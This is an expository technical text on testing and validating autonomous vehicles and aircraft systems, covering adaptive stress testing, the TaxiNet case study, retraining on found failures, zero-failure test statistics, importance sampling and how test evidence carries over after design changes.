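Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by choosing disturbances one at a time. After each choice, the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. It gets a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add up, and among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward.

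For example, the delivery vehicle's sensor might take a reading every 0.2 seconds. Each time, it has a 10% chance of dropping the reading, which delays detection by 2 m, and a 0.5% chance of restarting, which takes a second and delays detection by 10 m. On a dry road the vehicle has 2.5 m to spare, so it can cope with one dropped reading but not with two in a row or a restart. Two dropped readings have a probability of 1% and a score of −4.6, while a restart has a score of −5.3. The program should therefore settle on the two dropped readings, since they have the higher score.

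One way to find such a sequence is Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the disturbances it has tried as branches of a tree. One iteration could go as follows:

1. The program follows the branches that look most promising so far and reaches "first reading dropped".
2. It adds a new branch, "second reading dropped too".
3. It simulates the rest of the run with disturbances chosen by a simple rule, for example at random. The vehicle hits the obstacle.
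4. It uses the result to update the values of the new branch and the one it grew from, so later iterations are more likely to return there.

For long runs, a neural network can learn to choose the disturbances instead. Researchers have used adaptive stress testing on simulated cars and on aircraft collision avoidance systems.

The choice of method depends partly on the simulator. Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method need only a score at the end of each run, but they have to search over complete sequences of disturbances, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run. Tree search can reuse the beginning of a run, but only if the simulator can replay it exactly or restart from a saved state.

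### Describing the scenes to search

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that tests a system by varying meaningful features of a scene, such as the position of a car or the time of day. Altering a camera image pixel by pixel would mostly produce images that no camera would record. Developers describe the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which they can write, for example, that one car stands 5 to 8 m behind another, and assign probabilities to the options. VerifAI picks a scene, simulates the system in it, scores the run, and records the features and score in a table. It can choose scenes at random, spread them evenly, or use earlier scores to look for failures.

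In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle with traffic cones in front of it. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes when they were less than 15 m away. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Because the search used meaningful features, the developers could see what had gone wrong and add similar scenes to the training data.

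### TaxiNet: finding the failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI for a complete round of testing, diagnosis and retraining on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

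The researchers connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane and varied six parameters:

- the plane's starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 m;
- its starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 m on either side;
- its starting angle, up to 30° in either direction;
- the type of cloud, out of six;
- the amount of rain;
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm.

A plane that starts 8 m from the centreline violates Boeing's requirement immediately, so the researchers relaxed it for these runs. The plane had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The researchers chose the ranges so that a well-steered plane could always do this.

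They needed no clever search. In over 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet satisfied the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the plane left the runway altogether. The harder task was to find out why. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't simply look for gaps in the training data. (They later learned the details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.)

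Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet consistently performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were still bright. The researchers noticed in the images that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the poor results, they ran the system at evenly spaced times under a clear sky, once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without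 shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

To find which component was at fault, they also repeated the failed runs with the plane's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network.

### TaxiNet: repairing them

The researchers first retrained the network on a new image set of the same size, drawn at random from the Scenic program they had used for testing. They trained a second version on images whose parameters VerifAI had spread evenly over the same ranges. Both versions worked equally well at all times of day and under every type of cloud, but the second still failed at the runway intersection.

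For a third version, they overrepresented the difficult parts of the runway in the training images. They increased the share showing the stretch around the intersection from 20% to 50%, and the share showing the first 400 m, where TaxiNet had also struggled, from 20% to 35%. The share for the rest of the runway fell from 60% to 15%.

| Training images | Satisfied the requirement | Left the runway |
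|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, mostly from difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

The targeted version had the best overall results, but it did worse outside the intersection than the other two retrained versions. At the intersection, the plane now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The researchers suggest that further improvement might require larger training sets.

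In another experiment, the researchers took the version trained on random images, which satisfied the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. When the extra images were also random, the figure rose to 85%. When they came from a distribution of failures learned by the cross-entropy method, it stayed at 82%. When they showed only the intersection, it fell to 73%. This repair caused more failures than it removed, probably because the extra images misrepresented how often the network would encounter an intersection.

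All these figures come from one runway in one simulator. The training images and the test runs also came from the same or similar Scenic programs, so the results do not show how the retrained network would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues went through the loop only once. They note that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

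### Retraining on failures in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies run the loop continuously, finding new failures while the system is still learning. Müller and colleagues trained a simulated ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In every training round, the search created 16 new encounters with a second ship, running up to 320 simulations for each to find one in which the first ship broke a rule. The second ship also had to obey the rules, so that it could not force a violation. The encounters went into a pool of 1,024, from which the training program drew at random.

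The researchers compared three search methods, including simulated annealing, with ordinary training on random encounters. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 10,000 random encounters.

| Result in random encounters | Ordinary training | Training with failure search |
|---|---|---|
| A rule applied to the ship | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| The ship obeyed the rule when one applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
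| The ship broke no rule, including when none applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| The ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

Searching for failures and retraining the ship made it better at obeying the rules. The improvement was larger on encounters taken from the search, where compliance rose from 35.9% to at least 71.7% of the cases in which a rule applied. But in random encounters, the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, because the retrained ship got into more situations where a rule applied. It also made wider detours and reached its goal much less often, so if reaching the goal is part of the requirement, retraining caused more failures than it removed.

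Driving programs can become overcautious in a similar way. *ScenePilot* (2026) warns that retraining a program for too long on dangerous scenes can lead to a "degenerate stopping strategy", in which the car avoids collisions by not driving. The paper therefore tests the program at several stages of retraining and reports the best version.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trace part of the problem to scenes in which no driver could avoid a collision. If an obstacle drops onto the road 5 m ahead of a delivery vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the vehicle will hit it whatever it does. The training program therefore gives every response the same penalty, and the vehicle cannot learn which one is better. It can only learn to drive very slowly everywhere in case this happens again. A search rewarded only for collisions tends to produce such scenes. *RCG* (2025) also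 finds that such methods often make the other vehicles behave unrealistically.

To avoid unsolvable scenes, Mei and colleagues tested a rule-based expert driver in the generated scenes and trained their generator to favor those the expert could survive. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%, and the remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before. A second program predicts how likely the current driving program is to succeed in each scene, so that training can focus on scenes where it would probably fail. The researchers report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline method, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and dangerous traffic. However, the expert had privileged information, so some scenes classed as solvable may still be impossible for a car that relies on its sensors.

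Scenes can also target the cause of a failure. In Do, Cao and colleagues' *SPHINX* (2026), a program records which parts of the camera image influenced the steering, how uncertain the driving program was, and how its commands changed over time. An AI model that can process images turns this record into a diagnosis, and a language model uses the diagnosis to design new scenes. In one case, a car approaching on the wrong side of the road was clearly visible, but the driving program did not brake until the last moment. After retraining on scenes that required an early reaction, it braked in time.

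Across four driving programs, the average success rate in dangerous scenes rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. Two competing methods reached at most 70%. These are the largest gains in any of these studies, but Do and colleagues took the test scenes from the same three methods that supplied the training scenes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the programs would handle ordinary driving or dangers that none of the three methods would generate.

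*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) includes a test in normal traffic and concludes that its training improved general driving instead of harming it. The retrained car completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for a car trained with an older method called CAT, and it also drove faster. But CAT trains on dangerous scenes too, so the test doesn't show how a car trained on such scenes compares with one that wasn't. To find out whether a repair caused new failures, developers have to compare the system before and after the repair, on ordinary runs as well as dangerous ones, and check every requirement.

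### What the search takes for granted

A failure found in simulation matters only if the simulator is faithful enough that the failure could also happen in reality. A simulator can also miss real failures, which is harder to notice. Fremont and colleagues observed that X-Plane seemed to show rain only from a setting of about 25% upwards, so if light rain had confused TaxiNet, no number of simulated runs would have revealed it.

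A failure must also lie inside the search space to be found. TaxiNet's six parameters did not include snow or other aircraft, so the search could not find failures that depend on them. Developers who never thought of rain when designing the delivery vehicle would likewise leave it out of the search.

Finally, the requirement has to cover the harm it is meant to prevent. A plane that reached the centreline and then stopped would satisfy the requirement for TaxiNet, and so would one that followed the line into a parked aircraft. The search would give both runs a good score and report neither as a failure.

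### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds a failure, the developers can replay it and look for the cause. A search that finds nothing gives much weaker evidence. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a search that either returns counterexamples or reports "Failure" when it has used up its budget. "Failure" here means that the search has failed, and the system may still be unsafe.

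The number of possible runs explains part of this. If the researchers had divided five of TaxiNet's parameters into ten bands each and kept the six types of cloud, there would have been 600,000 combinations, and their 4,000 runs could have covered at most 0.7% of them. These parameters only set the conditions at the start of a run. If a disturbance could also take one of ten values in each of the 30 seconds, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences of disturbances.

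A guided search can do better than this suggests, but only if the score falls as the search gets closer to a failure. Weak brakes reduce the delivery vehicle's margin gradually, so a program that lowers the score will soon find a collision. But if the sensor's software crashes whenever its clock passes midnight, the vehicle still stops with 2.5 m to spare at 11:58 pm and at 12:02 am. The scores are the same on either side of the failure, so the search would find it only by chance.

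Developers can measure how well their runs cover the search space. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest region containing no runs. Smaller gaps leave less room for an undetected failure, but a failure as narrow as the midnight crash would fit into almost any gap. Dispersion is also hard to compute when there are many parameters. Developers can check the search by planting a known fault and seeing whether the program finds it, although the result applies only to similar faults.

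As the loop makes failures rarer, a search that finds none becomes weaker evidence of safety. At a failure rate of 45%, as in the original TaxiNet, a random search needs about two runs on average to find a failure. At a rate of one in a million, it needs a million runs on average, so a search with 4,000 runs would almost certainly find nothing even though the fault is still there. A guided search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate either, because the program does not choose conditions as often as they occur in real operation.

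## How many tests show that failures are rare enough?

A test series without failures can support an upper limit on P_fail, the failure probability of one fixed design, if the developers draw the runs at random so that each condition is as common in the tests as in real operation. For very low limits, the number of runs needed becomes impractical.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the delivery vehicle fails with probability p in each run, and no run affects another. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p and through n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p, the developers need a test that such a vehicle would pass at most 5% of the time:

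(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the developers need about 3/p runs without a failure. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956 runs.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a vehicle that passes is good enough. If a company tested 1,000 designs that all fail in exactly 1 of 10,000 runs, about 50 would pass, though none would have a failure rate below the limit.

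A good vehicle can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. Developers can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test in which one failure is acceptable, which takes about 4.7/p runs, but they have to decide this in advance. If they plan for 3/p runs, see one failure and then extend the test to 4.7/p, a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against such extensions for this reason.

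### Miles and flight hours

For a rate per mile, the rule becomes

distance = −ln(α) / A,

where A is the highest acceptable rate of harm and α is the chance that a system exactly at that rate passes. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, uses this formula in an annex. Its example is automatic emergency braking. If the system brakes for no reason, the car behind may run into it, so the annex limits needless braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard doesn't require a particular confidence level, and its example uses 67%. Raising this to 99% would make the distance about 4.2 times as long. (They print 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63%.)

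In *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In the United States, roughly one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

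It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are slightly safer than human drivers. If they are 20% safer, they would cause about 54 deaths in 6.8 billion miles, where human drivers would cause 68. Even over that distance, the developers would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. If the cars are 5% safer, the distance needed exceeds 100 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore estimate that testing would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries.

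Fleets have grown since then. But even if nobody had died in the 170 million driverless miles that Waymo cited in May 2026, the rule would only give an upper limit of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument about ultra-reliable software in 1993. A common target for critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. That would take about 34 years on 10,000 computers.

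Redundancy can reduce the testing needed only if developers can show that the redundant programs rarely fail together. If two independent programs each fail once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours, and 90,000 hours are enough to test each program. But two programs may fail on the same difficult input. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail together about once in three million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that developers cannot establish independence at this level by testing, because they would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they originally had to measure. Poddey and colleagues raise the same objection to reducing the test mileage for cars that combine several sensors. They consider it harder to demonstrate even limited independence than to drive the original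 distance.

Later proposals keep this arithmetic but change its inputs. Developers can count events that happen more often than the harm itself, use evidence from before the test, or make failures more common in simulation and then correct for the higher rate.

### Counting more frequent events

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. He read from RAND's graph that about one million miles would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) added in a reply that the cars would have to face the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and just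 as often. The proposal also assumes that driverless and human crashes are about equally severe. If a driverless car had fewer minor scrapes but hit an undetected obstacle at full speed, its crash rate would make it look safer than it is.

ISO 21448 includes a more careful version for emergency braking. Most needless braking harms nobody, so developers can calculate its acceptable rate by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that needless braking leads to harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that another car is following closely in 10% of cases, its driver can't avoid a collision in 20% of those, and half of these collisions injure someone. Then 1% of needless braking leads to an injury, so the acceptable rate of needless braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of injury, and the test distance is 100 times shorter. This reduction depends entirely on the three percentages.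 If a car is actually following closely in 30% of cases, the developers have driven only a third of the necessary distance.

Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. They record how close each situation came to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values, and estimate how often the distance would reach zero. In studies reviewed by Betschinske and colleagues, these estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than the zero-failure rule, but they varied with the measure of closeness. The method cannot work for failures that happen without near misses, such as the midnight crash of the sensor's software.

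### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the developers knew before testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to the same mailing list, calls this unrealistic because nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions. Its writer and colleagues had revisited RAND's problem, asking how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence.

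Bayesian statistics can answer this question by starting from a prior probability and updating it with each observation. For example, suppose a car is either good, causing one death per billion miles, or bad, causing one per 10 million. It drives 30 million miles without a death. A good car has a 97% chance of doing this and a bad one 5%. If the developers were 90% sure beforehand that the car was good, they can now be 99.4% sure. If they were only 50% sure, they can now be 95% sure. This example leaves out the rates in between, some of which would also be unacceptable and much harder to rule out. One writer concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

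The choice of prior can even shorten a test without any new evidence. If the developers treat all failure rates as equally plausible, the Bayesian calculation gives the same 3/p runs as the zero-failure rule. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the requirement to 1.9/p runs. Betschinske and colleagues therefore argue that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify less testing. They see potential in priors based on earlier vehicles but find no accepted method for constructing them. Even a small software change can make an earlier vehicle's failure rate a poor guide to the new one's.

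### Making failures common in simulation

In a simulator, developers can choose the conditions. Importance sampling uses this freedom to produce many failures and then corrects for their exaggerated frequency. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) the probability with which the developers choose it. Each run gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

P_fail ≈ (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all failed runs.

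Suppose the delivery vehicle drives at 8 m/s, and 0.1% of its emergency stops happen on ice. The town grits some streets, so the vehicle hits an obstacle in only 40% of the icy stops. The true failure probability is then 0.04% per emergency stop, but the developers don't know this. If they use Monte Carlo sampling, simulating 1,000 stops drawn at random with the same frequencies as in operation, they have a 67% chance of seeing no collision.

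Now they put ice into half of the 1,000 runs. About 200 of the 500 icy stops end in a collision. Each icy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.04%, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Monte Carlo sampling would take about 625,000 runs to be as precise.

The correction relies on p(x). If ice is really three times as common as it is in p(x), every weight for an icy run should be three times as large, and so should the estimate. The developers also have to include every condition that can cause a failure. If they never simulated fog, no weight could make up for the missing fog collisions. If they simulated it far too rarely, a single collision in fog could have an enormous weight and dominate the result.

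The ideal sampling distribution q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Specifying it exactly requires knowing the failure probability, which the test is meant to estimate, so recent methods try to learn an approximation during the test.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that predicts where a system fails and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In every round, their program chooses three new conditions to simulate: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. The first two choices initially favour conditions that are common in operation, and the third always does. After the last round, the program uses the fitted model instead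 of the simulator to predict success or failure at 250,000 points, and weights each point by its probability in operation to estimate the system's probability of failure.

The researchers applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images taken during landing. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway. They found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, where Monte Carlo sampling would have produced about six. They estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 images. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's errors were below 1%. Simpler ways of choosing the conditions, such as evenly or at random, gave errors between 17% and 58% on two of the problems.

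The estimate for the runway detector can't be checked against a known answer, and it could miss a small failure region between the simulated points. It also covers only two conditions. A grid with 500 values for each of six conditions would need about 16 quadrillion points, so Moss and colleagues expect to need other sampling methods for larger problems. They stress that the result depends largely on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which developers could learn from flight data. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work and was using it to supplement its certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

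Long runs cause a different problem. If a disturbance occurs at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A program that doubled the probability of the chosen disturbance at each of 40 steps would give the run a weight of less than one in a trillion. Weights can therefore differ so much that a few runs determine the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to choose each disturbance according to the system's state. For a pendulum that a controller must keep upright, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. A version of the cross-entropy method that ignored the state pushed the pendulum only one way and so missed half of the failures.

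The researchers tested their method on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs on each. The last three columns give the average error as a percentage of the reference value.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
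| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Delecki and colleagues summarise this as at most half the variance of the other methods, but the collision-avoidance result doesn't quite support that. The reference values, which come from 10 million Monte Carlo runs, are uncertain too. For the pendulum, those runs contained only about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a standard error of about 7%, so an error of 6% is about the smallest the comparison could show. Checking an estimate of one failure in a billion this way would take far more runs.

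On real roads, developers could in principle choose difficult test routes and then weight the results to reflect ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this. A route has so many relevant features, such as curves and traffic, that it is hard to estimate how much more common each combination is in the test than in ordinary driving.

### What the count takes for granted

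The zero-failure rule assumes that runs are independent. If the delivery vehicle makes 30,000 stops on ten dry days, and its failures depend mainly on the weather, the developers have closer to ten independent observations than 30,000. Ten days without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that failures occur on fewer than about 26% of days. Thirty thousand simulated runs have the same problem if they all reuse the same few recorded scenes.

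The test conditions also have to match the conditions of operation. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would complete 30,000 dry stops without a collision, and its developers would claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. In a town where 3% of its emergency stops take place on wet or icy roads, it would collide in all of those stops, so the true failure probability is 3%, which is 300 times the claimed limit.

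Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. If observers notice only half of the failures, 30,000 runs without a reported failure support a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 runs instead of 1. The result also covers only the kinds of failure that the test counts. The runway study counted missed runways, so it does not estimate how often the network reports a runway where there is none.

### Can anyone sample an open context?

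Of these assumptions, Poddey and colleagues consider the match between test and operation the hardest to justify. To choose test conditions that accurately represent an open context, developers have to know which of its features affect the machine. They might match the test routes to the town's weather, traffic and hours of daylight but overlook its metal fences, which could confuse the vehicle's radar. They would need a valid analysis of purpose, context and realization before they could trust the sample, and the surroundings may still change after the test. Poddey and colleagues therefore call it "fundamentally intractable" to validate such a system only by driving a certain number of miles.

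Once a vehicle is in service, developers can sample its trips at random without first listing the relevant features. If they choose 30,000 trips at random from all those that customers order in a year, metal fences will appear about as often as they do in operation, even if nobody has thought of them. The sample represents only that town and that year. Before release, there are no customer trips to sample, so developers have to predict where customers will send the vehicle. A safety driver who intervenes can also hide what would have happened otherwise.

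Even a perfect random sample can miss rare conditions. A condition that occurs on 1 in 10,000 trips has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 independent trips. If there are 100 such conditions, about five will probably remain unseen. The upper limit on the overall failure probability still holds, but the vehicle may fail every time it meets one of those five conditions, such as a particular type of wheelchair. Poddey and colleagues are especially concerned about such rare but systematic failures.

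They write that statistical arguments make an important contribution as part of a wider body of evidence. The delivery vehicle's developers could use physics to show that it stops in time whenever it brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more, and random measurements to estimate how often the streets have too little grip for that. Thirty thousand uneventful trips would then be evidence that the analysis had not missed anything common. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was funded by the car-parts manufacturer Continental, reach a compatible conclusion from the statistical side. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it. They also write that the distance driven counts as evidence only if developers can argue that the routes cover the relevant situations.

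## How much of the evidence survives a change to the design?

The zero-failure rule applies to one fixed design, but the design-validation loop keeps changing the design. Suppose the delivery vehicle hits an obstacle in run 12,000 of a 30,000-run test. In the ISO 21448 example that Betschinske and colleagues analyse, the vehicle would then fail the test. If the event could have done serious harm, the developers have to modify the system and begin a new test. They must then work out how much passing the new test would prove, and whether the first 12,000 runs still provide any evidence.

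### Testing until a design passes

A design that fails in exactly 1 of 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Suppose the developers' repairs achieve nothing, and they test up to ten such designs, each from the beginning, until one passes. The chance that a bad design passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The 5% limit applies to the chance of wrongly passing a design chosen before the test. If developers independently tested 45 inadequate designs, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 90%. Because the developers release whichever design passes, they need a limit on the error for the whole series.

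Developers can keep the overall chance of passing a bad design to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the attempts. With ten attempts, each test may pass a bad design only 0.5% of the time, which raises the number of runs per attempt from about 30,000 to ln(0.005)/ln(1 − 0.0001), or about 53,000. If they don't know how many attempts they will need, they can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first test then takes about 37,000 runs and the tenth about 99,000. Either way, the developers have to report every attempt, because a regulator who sees only the last test cannot tell how many came before it.

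If the developers want to continue testing after a failure without changing anything, they can use a sequential test. After each run, they compare how probable the results so far would be under two failure rates. Suppose the rates are 1 in 10,000, which is the limit, and 1 in 100,000. The developers accept a 5% chance of passing a vehicle at the limit and a 10% chance of rejecting one at the lower rate. By the standard formula, the vehicle passes after about 32,000 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 25,600 runs to the number needed. The developers reject the vehicle if the first failure comes within about 570 runs or the second within about 26,200.

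Betschinske and colleagues consider this flexibility the main advantage of such tests, since the shortest possible test is usually no shorter than before. They also found a published application that compared the acceptable rate with a worse one, so it did not limit the chance of passing an unacceptable system the way it was meant to. A sequential test still covers only one design, because if the developers repaired the vehicle halfway through, the count would mix two failure rates.

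### Repairs aimed at a known test suite

Fresh random runs are expensive, so developers often test every version on the same recorded scenes. Suppose a vehicle collides in 20 of a suite's 1,000 scenes. The engineers write a special rule for each of the 20, and the next version passes all 1,000. The zero-failure rule would put that version's failure probability below 0.3%, but it still fails on about 2% of new scenes. The zero-failure rule requires runs that had no influence on the design, and the engineers used these scenes to write the new version. Most real repairs are less crude, but a suite becomes less informative whenever developers fit the design to its details.

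The developers could keep a sealed set of scenes for each attempt. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to use one sealed set, called a holdout set, many times. Their program, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developers ask for an average, such as the share of scenes with a collision.
2. The program calculates it on the holdout set and on a training set that the developers may study freely.
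3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the holdout scenes.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single scene can influence the answers. Replacing one of the n holdout scenes changes the probability of any series of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn) and σ sets the amount of noise. When ε is small, the developers cannot fit the design closely to individual holdout scenes, whatever they ask. Doubling the budget B requires twice as many scenes to keep ε the same. A second version of the guarantee allows a small probability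 of exceptions, and the number of scenes it requires grows only with the square root of the budget.

All this assumes that the holdout scenes are independent samples of real operation and that the developers learn about them only through the program. The second assumption rules out a common way of repairing a system. The researchers who tested TaxiNet discovered the effect of the plane's shadow by looking at images, which they could not have done with holdout scenes. The program's one percentage point of noise matters little when developers compare success rates of 73% and 82%, but it hides a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Cutting the noise by a factor of 1,000 would take 1,000 times as many scenes for the same ε. Developers can use a reusable holdout set to compare early versions, but they still need fresh runs to show that failures are rare.

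### Starting again from zero

On the strictest view, any change invalidates the earlier evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that the usual statistical methods require the failure probability to be the same in testing and in use, so developers have to repeat the whole test after any change to the system or its surroundings. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a record of past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

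This protects against the small edit that ruins a good program. But a company that updated its cars every month, and restarted the count each time, would never complete the 300 million miles without a death that the zero-failure rule requires. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to call restarting the count draconian. They write that small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, if a little less so. It is difficult to say how much less relevant it is.

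### Extrapolating from the record of repairs

Reliability-growth models treat the history of failures and repairs as a trend. In a simple version, the number of failures in the first t kilometres is

N(t) = a·t^b,

where b is less than 1 if repairs make failures rarer. If the delivery vehicle fails 100 times in its first 10,000 km and 200 times in its first 40,000 km, then a = 1 and b = 0.5, and it now fails about once every 400 km. The failure rate halves each time the total distance quadruples. The developers would reach one failure per 10,000 km after 25 million km of driving and repairing, provided that the trend continued all the way.

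*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the times when a human driver took over from the car. Waymo was updating its software throughout. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) fits a growth model to two years of similar data from California and uses it to plan later tests.

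These trends are useful for planning, but they are weak evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, because it also depends on how well the safety drivers supervise and on the car's own safety systems. The rate could fall simply because drivers trusted the car more and took over less often. A growth model also assumes that the next repair will resemble the previous ones, so if an update introduces a serious fault, the trend will not show it on the day of release. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that leaves out methods for predicting reliability from development data, such as defect detection rates, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

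### How sure is anyone that the new version is no worse?

Conservative Bayesian inference lets developers carry some evidence forward without assuming a trend. Ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a complete prior, which developers can rarely justify. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst prior that fits those beliefs.

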